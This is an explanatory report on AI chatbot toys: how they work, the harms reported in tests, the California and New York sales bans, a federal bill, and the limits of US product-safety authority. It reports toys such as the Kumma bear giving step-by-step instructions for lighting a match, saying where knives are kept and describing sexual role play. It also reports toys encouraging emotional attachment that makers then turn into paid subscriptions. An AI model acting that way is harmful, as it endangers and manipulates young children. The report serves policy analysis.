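# Product-category bans and capability standards for consumer AI

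## AI toys and the two ways to regulate them

An AI toy is a physical toy, such as a teddy bear, doll or small robot, that uses a language model, usually running on remote servers, to hold unscripted conversations. A language model is a program, like those behind ChatGPT, that has learned from huge amounts of text to write plausible replies. In March 2026, the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) told the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that an Amazon search for "AI toys" returned more than 2,000 hits, priced from under $10 to $999. Hits are not distinct products, so this is a loose measure, but the supply is clearly large. *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, the yearly toy-safety survey of the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, reports over 1,500 AI toy companies in China alone (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025).

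As of December 2026, California has banned AI chatbot toys for four years and New York for five. The European Union has no such ban and lets a company sell a toy once it has shown that the toy meets EU safety requirements. According to *SB 867* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026), the California bill covers any toy that includes a "companion chatbot", an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by sustaining a relationship. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's ban on November 24 (King, *New York bans AI chatbot toys*, 2026).

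### How an AI toy works

Toy makers choose when a toy's microphone records, and the three toys that Murray and colleagues got working in 2025 each record at different times. Kumma, a teddy bear from FoloToy, records while the child holds down a button in its paw. Miko 3, a small robot with a screen for a face, starts recording after the words "Hey Miko" and stops ten seconds after the child stops talking. Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket unrelated to the AI model of that name, records everything within earshot whenever it is on.

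Speech recognition software then turns the recording into text, often on another company's servers, so the recording leaves the house. Transcription errors matter because the language model works from the text alone. The Miko 3 robot's software sometimes turned "Hey Miko, dance" into "CS GO Dance", and the robot replied with a remark about Counter-Strike, a shooting game for players of 17 and over. Small children's speech is harder to transcribe than adults' speech. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Robot-Assisted Learning of Morphological Structures in Preschool* (2025) describes a robot that plays a guessing game with preschoolers who have language difficulties. In one round, a child mispronounced the right answer, the software transcribed it as "dig", and the robot told the child the guess was almost correct.

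The toy maker's software adds instructions to the text before sending it to the model. *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026) describes this step in unusual detail for ToyTalk, a research system for toys that children design themselves. ToyTalk sends the instructions in a fixed order: an administrative directive, a safety directive, the toy's profile, material about the course the class is following, guidance on tools, the toy's persona and character traits, and the format of the answer. It also sends the 12 most recent messages (six exchanges) and a running summary of everything earlier, written by a language model. Details from earlier in the conversation reach the model only if the summary includes them.

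The model is usually general-purpose, meaning it can perform many tasks and companies build it into many different products. The toy connects to it over the internet. The model generates a new reply each time, with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers on different days. Speech synthesis software reads the reply aloud through the toy's speaker.

Guardrails are the instructions, filters and training meant to keep a model's replies within set limits. In a toy, the model company trains the model to avoid certain subjects, and the toy maker adds its own instructions and sometimes its own filters. Parents may also get limited control; Miko, for example, let them block up to 15 words or phrases. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows longer. Miko 3 mostly avoided this problem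 because it remembered so little of a conversation, which made it a duller companion but left less room for the conversation to drift. When a researcher told the robot that his favourite colour was blue and immediately asked what his favourite colour was, it had no answer.

The companies also handle records of conversations differently. Curio says it deletes the audio promptly and keeps the transcript for 90 days, and parents can read it in full in a phone app. Miko's app offered only summaries of use, and it showed 19 minutes for a week in which the researchers had used the robot for over an hour. FoloToy gave parents no record.

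Talking dolls existed long before AI toys. Even Mattel's internet-connected Hello Barbie of 2015, which also sent children's voices to a company's servers, answered by picking the best match from thousands of lines prepared by writers. The company could therefore review everything the doll would say before putting it on sale. An AI toy generates its replies as the child talks to it, so nobody can review them in advance. AI toys thus inherit an old privacy problem, but the problem of unpredictable replies is largely new.

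### The toy maker and the model company

According to OpenAI's *Is ChatGPT safe for all ages?*, ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13, older children need a parent's consent, and in a class of under-13s an adult must operate the chatbot. OpenAI also confirmed to Murray and colleagues that nobody under 13 may use any of its models. Yet at least three of the four toys that Murray and colleagues bought seemed to rely in part on OpenAI's models, and Curio markets its toy rocket for ages 3 to 12.

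Both facts can be true because of how companies sell models. Someone who opens ChatGPT is OpenAI's own user, whereas a toy maker is a developer that pays for access to the model, builds a product around it, and deals with the child and the parents itself. OpenAI's usage policies require developers to "keep minors safe" and not to expose them to sexual, violent or self-harm content. The company also offers tools that detect harmful content, and it monitors traffic for violations. Murray and colleagues could not establish whether toy makers have to use those tools, or whether they do. In *Five biggest toys banned for children in New York* (Giella, 2026), R.J. Cross of PIRG said two years of testing had shown that toy makers are not always capable of adding the right guardrails to models made for adults.

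A model company can cut off a developer that breaks its rules, as OpenAI did with FoloToy, but it is hard to tell how much that achieved. Futurism's *Model Behavior* reports that FoloToy went on advertising access to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models, while OpenAI told PIRG that the ban still stood. FoloToy may have advertised access it did not have, or opened a new account under another name. It may also have been using one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, so OpenAI would have no account to close. Google forbids developers to use its AI in any product for minors, but PIRG still found at least five toys online whose sellers claimed to use Gemini models.

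Accounts of AI toy tests can misidentify the model that produced a reply. In one of the better-known replies from the 2025 tests, Kumma cheerfully explained step by step how to light a match. The analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this reply under a description of Kumma as a bear that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the researchers had switched the bear to a model from the French company Mistral, which any owner could do on a web page. By November 2026, according to Giella, PIRG thought that FoloToy had fixed its weak guardrails but had become less open about which model its toys use.

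Control over what a child hears is split between the toy maker and the model company. The toy maker picks the model, writes its instructions, and decides when the microphone records and how long to keep the data. The model company sets the model's default behavior and can later change or withdraw the model. A rule that binds only the toy maker puts duties on the firm that knows the product best but knows less about the model than the model company does.

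### The harms at issue

The harm that gets the most attention is dangerous or sexual content. When asked where to find knives in the house, Kumma suggested a kitchen drawer or a knife block and advised asking an adult. It also described sexual role play in detail during conversations of up to an hour. Adults steered those conversations, and Murray and colleagues concede that a child would be unlikely to ask the same questions in the same way. But Kumma answered the question about knives without any steering, and a four-year-old might well ask it.

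Emotional dependence is harder to define. The Miko 3 robot came with a card addressed to "Dear best buddy", and when a researcher asked it how it would feel if he left, it replied that it would feel very sad. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that studies young people and technology, found that some makers promote a toy as an always-available companion but cap free use at 30 hours a month, so the child's attachment becomes a reason for the parents to subscribe.

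However, the evidence that toys cause lasting dependence is thin. The gravest cases in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis are the suicides of Sewell Setzer, 14, and Adam Raine, 16, who had both been talking to chatbot apps. Most of the analysis's figures on loneliness and heavy use also come from app users. Applying this evidence to small children with AI toys is an extrapolation, but a reasonable one. The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics argued in support of the bill that young users often do not fully understand that they are talking to an artificial system. But nobody has yet followed children with AI toys over several years, and the effect could be larger or smaller than in teenagers.

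AI toys reduce children's privacy because they have to listen in order to converse. Murray and colleagues cite one expert's estimate that a three-second recording may be enough to clone a voice. Fraudsters have used cloned voices to persuade parents that their child has been kidnapped. Miko's policy allowed it to keep biometric data, which can include face recognition data, for up to three years. A child who sees the toy as a friend may also confide in it without realising that a company, and often several, will receive what the child says.

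Rachel Franz of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, said the harms of AI toys include displacing "human-to-human interactions and time to play with all their senses", in a statement quoted in OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association told a Senate committee that the effects of bots coming between small children and their caregivers are unknown but likely damaging. Some in the industry share this worry. Sherrie Rollins Westin, who runs Sesame Workshop, the producer of *Sesame Street*, has ruled out an AI-powered Elmo because it might compete with the connection between adult and child. *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (Klein, 2026) reported that Common Sense Media advised keeping the toys away from children under 5 and using "extreme caution" between 6 and 13.

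None of these harms is physical in itself, though some can lead to bodily injury. A child may act on dangerous information, and Setzer killed himself after a chatbot had become his closest friend. In such cases the danger comes from the conversation, but toy-safety rules developed around hazards in the object, such as sharp edges, lead paint, magnets and batteries. American emergency rooms see at least 150,000 toy-related injuries and deaths a year among children 14 and under, but these usual statistics would not include a child who had grown too attached to a robot.

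AI toys may also have benefits. Murray and colleagues point to a study in which a chatbot improved results in elementary school classes in English as a foreign language, and the guessing-game robot for preschoolers showed some promise in working around speech that the software had misheard. These are specialised teaching tools rather than plush companions. Cross told Giella that there could be room for toys like these, but she did not think the products now on sale were of that kind.

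### Bans and standards

A category ban forbids making or selling a class of product, however safe an individual item may be. Padded crib bumpers, for example, have been illegal to sell in the United States since 2022, even if a company believes its own bumper is harmless. A moratorium is a category ban with an expiry date, like a town's one-year halt on building permits while it rewrites its zoning plan. The California and New York laws are both moratoriums.

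Unlike a category ban, a capability standard allows a company to sell a product if the company can show that the product does, or cannot do, specified things. The American small-parts rule for toys for children under 3 is a simple example. A toy fails if it has or sheds a part that fits entirely inside a tube 2.25 inches long and 1.25 inches wide, about the size of a small child's fully expanded throat. Before a product goes on sale, the maker or an outside body shows that it meets the rules through a procedure called conformity assessment. For children's products in the United States, this means third-party testing for hazards like lead, small parts and sharp edges.

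The tube gives the same result no matter who uses it. An equivalent test for conversation is much less obvious, because the same toy may answer the same question differently an hour later. Much of the disagreement between supporters of bans and supporters of standards is about whether such a test is possible. The two tools can also be used in sequence, with a ban allowing time to write a standard. Steve Padilla, the state senator who wrote California's bill, said in Axios' *A California lawmaker looks to ban AI chatbots in toys* that its purpose was to hold the toys back until their harms are understood, and that standards for what may go to market were achievable.

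Bans and standards both have to work for a technology that is changing quickly and is not confined to toys. California defined a toy as a product that its manufacturer designed or intended for children under 18 to use in play. The model inside a banned toy bear can also run in a phone, a pair of glasses or a household robot, and a child can talk to it there. A comparison of bans and standards therefore has to cover which protects children better now and which will still work when the AI is more capable and the product is not a toy.

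## What a category ban covers: the California and New York laws

A legislature that bans a class of goods has to decide which physical products the ban covers, which function makes a product illegal, what audience the product is for, which acts become illegal, how long the ban lasts and who enforces it. California and New York made these decisions in 2026. California's SB 867 (chapter 189 of that year's statutes) became law on September 10, and New York's S.9408A (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) followed on November 24. H.R. 8382, which Representative Moore of Utah introduced in Congress in April, would go further than either law (U.S. House of Representatives, *To prohibit the manufacture and conveyance of certain products for children*, 2026).

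| | California, SB 867 | New York, S.9408A | Federal proposal, H.R. 8382 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical product | Toys | Toys | Toys, and articles for sleep, feeding or teething |
| Forbidden function | Companion chatbot | AI companion | Any AI that holds interactive conversations |
| Intended audience | Under 16 | 12 and under | 12 and under for toys, 3 and under for the other articles |
| Forbidden acts | Making, selling, exchanging, holding for sale, offering to retailers | Making, selling, exchanging, distributing, holding for sale | Making for sale, importing, selling or otherwise conveying, offering, distributing |
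| Duration | Until January 1, 2031 | Five years from the effective date | No end date |
| Enforcement | Lawsuits by injured people, for $1,000 or more per violation | Attorney general, up to $15,000 per day for each violation | Federal product safety law |

Neither state ban is in force yet. SB 867 doesn't specify a start date, but most California bills take effect on the January 1 after signing, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), so the ban should run for four years from January 1, 2027. New York's law takes effect on February 22, 2027, the ninetieth day after signing, and expires in February 2032. Hughes (2026) pointed out in *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* that the law starts too late for the 2026 holiday season.

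### Which toys, and for whom

California's age limit changed twice. The first draft, the California State Senate's *An act to add and repeal Chapter 22.6.5* (2025), covered toys for children 12 and under, the same limit as in federal toy law. A February amendment had raised the limit to under 18 by the time of the April analysis, the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 867 (Padilla)* (2026), and it was still under 18 in June. After two more rounds of amendment, on August 13 and 27 according to LegiScan's *CA SB867* (2026), the limit was under 16. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk* is inconsistent, giving the age as 16 in two places and 18 in a third.

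The August amendments also changed what counts as a toy. Earlier versions covered any product that its manufacturer "designed or intended" for play. The signed law covers physical products that a company has "designed, marketed, or manufactured" for children under 16 to play with. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* objected that the under-18 version could cover online learning platforms designed to include play. The word "physical" answers part of that objection by excluding apps and websites. The word "marketed" broadens the ban, because a company that advertises a product to children can now bring it under the law even if the manufacturer built it for adults.

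The California statute has no exemption for physical learning robots that are educational, although the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics told the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that the bill did not prohibit educational technologies. Such a robot is legal if it is not for play, or if its AI is not a companion chatbot. It is hard to argue that a robot that teaches through games is not for play.

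New York's definition of a children's toy comes from federal law and covers any product that the manufacturer designed or intended for a child of 12 or younger to use in play. *Title 15* of the U.S. Code lists four factors to consider in deciding whom a product is for. They are the manufacturer's statement or label, if it is reasonable; the packaging and advertising; whom consumers commonly think the product is for; and the age guidelines of the staff of the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). California's statute has no such list, so its courts will have to work out their own.

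H.R. 8382 uses the same federal definition and adds child care articles, meaning products that help children aged 3 and under to sleep, feed, suck or teethe. A talking sleep soother for a crib would be illegal under the federal proposal, but its legality under the state laws would depend on whether a soother is something a baby plays with.

### The forbidden function

A California law on the duties of chatbot operators had already defined "companion chatbot" in 2025. Under that definition, the system must give adaptive, human-like replies and be capable of satisfying a user's social needs, "including by exhibiting anthropomorphic features" and by keeping up a relationship over several interactions. Anthropomorphic features are human-like ones, such as a name, a personality or talk of feelings.

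Three kinds of product are exempt. The first is bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service, internal research or technical help. The second is video-game bots that stick to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. The third is stand-alone smart speakers that do not sustain a relationship across interactions and whose output is not likely to stir the user's emotions.

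New York's definition is narrower. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) defines an "AI companion" as a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" by keeping information from earlier interactions to personalise later ones, asking unprompted emotional questions, and sustaining a dialogue about matters personal to the user. The definition joins these three criteria with "and", so a system that lacks any one of them is not an AI companion, and a toy containing it is not a chatbot toy.

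A toy maker could therefore instruct its model never to ask a child an unprompted question about feelings, and then argue that its bear is legal in New York. The bear might still explain where to find knives, because dangerous content is not part of the definition. New York may still regulate such a toy under a different law. New York State Senate bill S.9051-B, on unsafe chatbot features, covers any generative system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", even if it has no memory and asks no emotional questions, and Hochul signed a law on that subject in October. But that kind of law regulates how a chatbot behaves and does not ban the sale of the toy.

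California's law applies to a system based on what it is capable of, while New York's applies based on what it was designed to do. The difference is large for a general-purpose model. The model inside a toy can usually act as a friend if a child treats it as one, whatever the company intended, and that capability may be enough for California's law to apply. New York's attorney general would have to show that the toy was designed to act as a friend, perhaps by using the instructions the toy maker sends to the model or its advertising for the toy.

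H.R. 8382 avoids both questions. It defines a chatbot as any technology that uses AI or machine learning to hold interactive conversations with a user, and doesn't mention companionship, memory or emotion. This definition is much easier to apply, but it is broad. A plastic dinosaur that answers only questions about dinosaurs would be illegal. A doll like Hello Barbie might be too, because speech recognition relies on machine learning even when a writer has prepared every reply.

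Hello Barbie is also hard to classify under California's definition. The definition does not require a language model, and according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the doll could store details from a conversation and bring them up weeks later. But its replies may not count as "adaptive," because the doll chooses them from thousands of written lines.

These definitions bring category bans closer to capability standards. The federal statute banning inclined infant sleepers applies to sleep surfaces that slope by more than ten degrees, which can be measured directly. A ban on companion chatbots in toys, by contrast, identifies products by what their software can do, so in effect it prohibits one capability within one class of goods. It still allows the same toy without the chatbot and the same chatbot on a phone.

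A category ban still requires some testing. Regulators no longer have to establish that a toy is safe, which is the hard part, but in a disputed case someone still has to establish that it is a companion. This will be quick for a bear that introduces itself as a child's best friend, but it could require expert witnesses for a robot that mostly teaches spelling.

A capability standard can also turn into a ban. AB 1064, a California bill of 2025, would have kept companion chatbots from children unless the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain conduct, such as encouraging self-harm. According to the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill because its restrictions were so broad that they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of such products. If no company can show that its chatbot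 is incapable of something, a rule that requires such proof keeps every chatbot off the market. A year later Newsom signed an outright ban, but it covered only toys.

### Forbidden acts and enforcement

Both state bans apply to trade, so families may keep and use the AI toys they already own. Neither law requires companies to recall toys they have already sold or to switch off the chatbots in them. Shops cannot sell off old stock once the bans take effect, because both laws forbid holding the toys for sale as well as selling them. H.R. 8382 would also forbid anyone to "otherwise convey" a chatbot toy to another person. Read literally, that includes a parent who gives a used toy to a relative, though an agency seems unlikely to pursue such a case.

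California left enforcement mainly to private lawsuits. A person who suffers "injury in fact" from a violation can ask a court to stop it and can recover attorney's fees, plus actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A parent whose child was harmed would clearly qualify. A parent who only bought a banned toy might argue that the purchase price was the injury, and if courts accept that, a popular toy could expose its maker to thousands of claims. Public prosecutors can also sue under California's general unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices.

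In New York, by contrast, only the attorney general can sue under S.9408A, and does not have to prove that the toy injured anyone. The penalty of up to $15,000 a day for each violation is large enough to matter to a small importer.

New York's prohibition appears to cover more parties than its enforcement clause. The prohibition applies to any person or firm that makes, distributes or sells a chatbot toy, but the attorney general can act only against an "operator", defined as a business that operates or provides an AI companion in a children's toy. A shop that sells a talking bear arguably "provides" the companion inside it, but another definition in the same law lists operators, manufacturers, sellers and distributors separately, which suggests that they are different parties. Hughes reported that the law applies to online and physical retailers, which is true of the prohibition, but the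 attorney general may have trouble collecting a penalty from a retailer. The bill's first print, also titled the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), avoided this problem by allowing suits against any person or firm that broke the law.

The California Retailers Association asked lawmakers to make a shop liable only if it "knowingly" sold a banned toy, a test California uses elsewhere in consumer law. Lawmakers did not add the word, so the statute as written makes a shop liable even if it did not know what the toy contained. The retailers' objection has some force. A retailer can tell that a toy talks, but not whether it remembers the child from one day to the next, and makers do not always disclose which model they use. But a knowledge requirement would give online marketplaces a reason not to ask sellers about their products, and thousands of AI toys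 come from companies that few American shoppers have heard of.

The Civil Justice Association of California also opposed the bill, arguing that its definition of a toy could extend well beyond ordinary children's products and that without "clear, objective standards" the law would invite litigation and uneven enforcement. The August amendments partly addressed these objections by adding "physical" and lowering the age, but they did not change the definition of a companion chatbot, which is the source of most of the uncertainty.

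### The missing study

The first print of New York's bill also ordered four officials, including the attorney general and the commissioner of mental health, to report within four years on the risks and benefits of chatbot toys. The report was to cover 15 subjects, including emotional attachment, effects at different stages of development, whether parents use parental controls, and how the companies make money. It would have reached the legislature a year before the ban expired.

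S.9408A does not provide for a study. The New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A11144B* (2026) shows that the first Assembly amendment also removed the study and the last one did not restore it. A June 2 release from the bill's sponsor, the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (2026), cited the bill by its amended number but still described an interagency task force that would study the toys during the ban. The release presumably reused an older description.

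New York's legislature could restore the study requirement, since it often amends a law in the session after the governor signs it. The agencies could also do the study without an order. California's statute doesn't require a study either, or require any agency to write a safety standard before 2031. Both states have set aside years to work out how to regulate these toys, but neither has assigned anyone to do that work.

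### Hard cases

New York's ban probably does not cover a toy that forgets everything between sessions, because the law's definition of an AI companion requires it to retain information from prior interactions. An attorney general might argue that the last few exchanges of the same conversation are "prior interactions", but that reading seems strained because the law is about sustained relationships.

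Whether California's law bans a toy without memory depends on the word "including". If the word introduces examples of how a chatbot can meet social needs, the toy can still be a companion chatbot, but if it introduces requirements, the toy is legal. The smart-speaker exemption favors the first reading. It applies only to speakers that do not sustain a relationship across interactions, and it would be unnecessary if such speakers were never companion chatbots. But legislatures often write redundant exemptions out of caution, and a court could accept either reading.

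A "16+" label on a robot does not determine whether either state's ban applies. New York's test includes whether the label is reasonable and what consumers think the product is for, so a plush robot with big eyes and a lullaby mode would still count as a toy for small children. It would also be banned in California, where the test is whether the company designed or marketed it for children under 16. A robot that really is for 14-year-olds is illegal in California but legal in New York. Neither ban covers a robot that a company designs and sells for adults, even if children play with it.

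Suppose a company sells a plush bear with a pocket for a phone, and a parent opens a chatbot app and puts the phone inside. A child would see this as an AI toy, but legally the bear is a phone case, and a phone is not a toy. It is less clear how the laws apply if the bear comes with its own app. California forbids a toy that "includes" a companion chatbot, and a company could argue that the app is a separate product. New York's wording fits this case better because it covers an AI companion "embedded in or integrated with" a toy, and an app that moves the bear's mouth is quite plausibly integrated with it.

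The word "includes" raises a more basic problem, because the chatbot in almost every AI toy runs on a remote server rather than in the toy. A court is unlikely to accept this as a defence, since the California law would then ban hardly anything.

A removable chatbot module is illegal in both states if the company sells it already fitted to the toy and the software meets the state's definition. A module sold separately may well count as a toy itself if the packaging shows it clipped to a teddy bear. Neither ban applies if the company sells the module as a general-purpose voice pendant for all ages, even if parents then clip it to a toy.

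Neither ban covers an ordinary smart speaker, because it is not meant for children to play with. An owl-shaped speaker with a storytelling mode for children is a less clear case. California's exemption would cover it only as long as it does not sustain a relationship and is unlikely to provoke an emotional response, which a good bedtime story is meant to do. As companies give their voice assistants better memory and more natural conversation, fewer speakers will meet those conditions. In New York, Senator Gounardes's release includes "voice-activated devices" among chatbot toys, but the statute does not mention them, so the owl would be banned only if it qualified as both a children's toy and an AI companion.

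The worst gap concerns software updates. A company could sell an internet-connected bear that plays songs, and six months later send it an update that turns it into a companion. The sale would be legal because the bear had no chatbot at the time. Neither law lists sending an update as a forbidden act, and it may not count as making, selling or distributing a toy. New York's law comes close to covering updates, because the company that runs the chatbot is the "operator" that the attorney general can sue. But the suit has to rest on one of the listed acts, and running a chatbot is not among them.

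A court might treat the update as an evasion of the ban if the company had planned it from the start, for instance if it had advertised the coming feature on the box. A court would find that harder if the company had genuinely changed its mind. Legislators could close the gap by forbidding anyone to provide a companion chatbot through a toy, regardless of when the toy was sold. That would also shut down the AI toys that children already own, which both states have so far avoided.

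### Whether federal law could displace the bans

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. The AI policy framework that the White House published in March 2026 cannot override state law because it is a policy statement, not a law. If Congress turned it into a statute that overrode state AI laws, whether the toy bans survived would depend on how that statute treated child safety.

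The existing law most likely to affect the state bans is the Consumer Product Safety Act, which the CPSC enforces. One of the Act's stated purposes is to minimise conflicting state and local rules. Under section 26, once a federal safety standard covers a particular risk of injury from a product, a state may not keep a different requirement for that risk unless it gets an exemption. The federal toy standard covers physical hazards, not what a toy tells a child, so it probably does not block the state bans.

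H.R. 8382 has no clause overriding or protecting state law. This would probably matter little, since a company that obeyed the broader federal ban would nearly always be obeying New York's as well. California's ban would still add toys for children aged 13 to 15, which the federal ban would not cover. For younger children, the states' expiry dates would matter much less, because the federal ban would continue after 2032.

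The state bans would be more open to legal challenge under a federal standard for safe conversation than under a federal ban. If the CPSC had the authority to adopt such a standard and used it, a manufacturer whose toy met the standard could argue that California and New York were imposing a different requirement for the same risk.

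## What a capability standard requires, and who can set one

Setting a capability standard for AI toys means choosing a kind of requirement and finding a body with the legal power to impose it and the skill to check compliance. The CPSC fills that role for physical hazards in American toys, but in February 2026 it declined to do so for toys' conversations.

### Four kinds of standard

A design standard prescribes how a company must build a product. One for AI toys could require the microphone to record only while the child holds down a button, as Kumma's does. An inspector can check this in a minute, but the button doesn't control the toy's replies. The regulator also has to know in advance which design is safe, and a rule written around this year's toys may be pointless for next year's.

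A performance standard sets a required result and lets the maker choose the method. The small-parts tube is an example, because a company can use any design that keeps parts too big to swallow. For conversation, a regulator might require that a toy refuse to help a child find knives, and that it do so in at least 999 of 1,000 test conversations. Companies could then use whichever model and filters worked best. This only makes sense if the regulator can measure the result, and whether it can is disputed even for dangerous information. Measuring emotional dependence would be harder still, because nobody has settled what to count.

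A management-based standard requires the company to identify a product's risks, decide how to reduce them, write this down, and repeat the process when the product changes. Before letting owners switch Kumma to a Mistral model, for example, FoloToy would have had to consider what that model might tell a child about matches. This approach suits products that vary a lot and that their makers understand better than any regulator does, which describes AI toys fairly well. But a company can follow the process and still sell a bad toy, and the standard mostly produces paperwork unless someone outside the company reviews the documentation critically.

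The fourth kind is a limit on functions, such as a rule that a talking dinosaur may talk only about dinosaurs. The U.S. Senate's *Children's Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act of 2026* (2026), a bill discussed below, uses this idea in its definitions, which exclude educational products that work within a "closed, curriculum-bound instructional domain" and cannot hold an open-ended conversation outside it. Such a toy needs much less testing and is unlikely to become a child's closest confidant. An inspector can easily verify the limit from the design if the toy picks from stored answers. But if it runs on a general-purpose model with instructions to stick to dinosaurs, the limit is another guardrail, and someone has to test whether a persistent four-year-old can get the toy to talk about other subjects.

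### When federal law allows a ban

The Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 lets the CPSC set safety standards for products and, as a last resort, ban them. Under section 7, a standard can consist of performance requirements or requirements for warnings and instructions. Under section 8, the agency can ban a product only if it finds that the product presents an unreasonable risk of injury and that "no feasible consumer product safety standard" would adequately protect the public.

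The second finding might be easier to make for AI toys than for most products. If nobody can write a reliable test for conversation, a performance standard is not feasible, and a warning label does little for a child who cannot read. A toy company that argues conversation is too unpredictable to test therefore helps the case for a ban. But the agency would still have to prove the risk of injury, and courts can be demanding about that proof.

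The usual example is urea-formaldehyde foam, an insulating material that installers made on site and pumped into walls. CPSC's *Commission To Propose a Ban of Urea Formaldehyde Foam Insulation* reported that more than 500,000 homes already had the foam and that the agency had received about 1,600 complaints of breathing difficulties, irritation and nausea. Animal studies had also linked formaldehyde gas to cancer. The trade report *CPSC bans sale, use of UF insulation* attributed the gas mainly to poor installation, but added that people in the field thought no voluntary standard was possible. The case somewhat resembles that of AI toys, because installers made the foam afresh in each house, so a good sample from one house presumably revealed little about the next.

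The ban passed by four votes to one and allowed exemptions for individual companies (CPSC 1982). In April 1983 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, struck it down in *Gulf South Insulation v. CPSC*. The agency had relied on home and laboratory tests, residents' complaints and a National Academy of Sciences report. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Gulf South Insulation v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983), the court held that this was not substantial evidence, meaning enough for a reasonable person to accept the agency's conclusion. The CPSC asked for a rehearing, alleging several factual and legal errors. The ban ended when the Solicitor General, who represents the government in the Supreme Court, decided not to appeal. CPSC's *Ban On UFFI Lifted* quotes him as saying that he did not disagree with the ban itself.

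Section 8 binds only the CPSC. Congress can ban a product without making either finding, as it did with crib bumpers. The agency had proposed a safety standard for them, but the Safe Sleep for Babies Act banned them outright, and CPSC's *Ban of Crib Bumpers* (2023) added that ban to the agency's rules. State legislatures can do the same, so California and New York never had to show that a standard would fail.

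Congress has also combined a ban with a study. In 2008 it limited three phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic, to 0.1 percent in toys and child care articles. It put the same limit on three more phthalates in child care articles and in toys that fit in a child's mouth, but only until the CPSC issued a final rule. The same provision required the agency to appoint an expert panel on the health effects and gave the panel 18 months to finish its examination. The interim ban lasted until the agency made a decision, whereas the state bans on AI toys will expire on a fixed date, regardless of what has been learned by then.

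### How the toy standard became law

Most of the physical rules for American toys come from F963, a standard written by a private body, ASTM International. Congress made nearly all of it mandatory in the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008. Under the U.S. Code, ASTM notifies the CPSC when it revises the standard, and the new version becomes binding 180 days later unless the agency decides within the first 90 days that the revision does not make toys safer.

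A private committee thus drafts federal toy law, and the toy industry plays a large part in the drafting. In 2023 Joan Lawrence, a senior vice president of the Toy Association, the industry's trade group, chaired the ASTM subcommittee (The Toy Association, *Toy Association Monitors Revision Process for F963 Toy Standard*, 2023). The subcommittee also has members from outside the industry, including medical experts.

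ASTM International's *Standard Consumer Safety Specification for Toy Safety* (2023), the current edition of F963, covers possible hazards that the public may not readily recognise, in normal use or after reasonably foreseeable abuse. Its wording could include a toy bear that gives advice about matches, but the subcommittee has worked on physical hazards. The latest revision changed the rules on batteries, expanding materials, projectiles and noise. The projects that The Toy Association listed for future editions included water beads and ride-on toys that look like all-terrain vehicles, but nothing on AI. ASTM has to revise F963 every five years, so the next edition is due in 2028, before either state ban expires.

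A laboratory accredited by the CPSC must test a toy before its maker or importer can certify that it meets F963. Feldman (2026) told the industry's Toy Fair in February that from July 8 importers would have to file the certificate data electronically before bringing goods into the country (*Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman of the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission*). The change adds no new tests, but it should help officials pick which shipments to inspect.

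This system depends on reliable laboratories. Feldman said the CPSC was revoking the accreditation of Chinese laboratories that had issued falsified test reports. He also said that Chinese goods make up a third of the consumer imports the agency oversees but more than three quarters of the violations it finds. A laboratory willing to fake a lead test would find it even easier to fake a judgement about whether a toy's replies were manipulative. Even an honest laboratory's certificate describes the toy only as it was on the day of the test. That is fine for plastic, but the model company may replace the model a week later.

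### The limits of the CPSC's authority

In January 2026 three senators asked the CPSC what independent testing AI toys go through before sale and what further authority it needed from Congress. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Klobuchar, Markey Raise Concerns on the Use of AI in Toys* lists all their questions. In a reply dated February 13, Feldman told Congress that the agency lacked explicit authority to evaluate non-physical hazards such as mental or emotional harm.

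Three days later, in the Toy Fair speech, Feldman said the CPSC's job of protecting people from unreasonable risk of injury had always been about physical injury. He said the agency was "not a content regulator" and was neither equipped nor authorised to evaluate psychological harm. He thought doing so would risk exceeding the limits Congress had set.

He also excluded physical harm "not proximately caused by a product's physical characteristics or operation". Suppose a toy explains how to light a match, and the child tries it and gets burned. The agency arguably has authority, because talking is how a talking toy operates. If "physical" also modifies "operation", though, the agency could act against a toy with an overheating battery but not one that gives a child dangerous advice. The narrower reading fits better with the remark about content.

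If Feldman is right about the law, the CPSC can neither ban AI toys for their conversation nor set a standard for it, because both powers depend on a risk of injury. A future chairman could take a broader view, but a manufacturer would probably challenge it in court. Feldman also said that the agency's data showed no real-world injuries from putting AI into toys, though injury data would hardly capture the harms that Feldman considers outside the agency's authority. In the foam case, the court struck down the ban despite 1,600 complaints.

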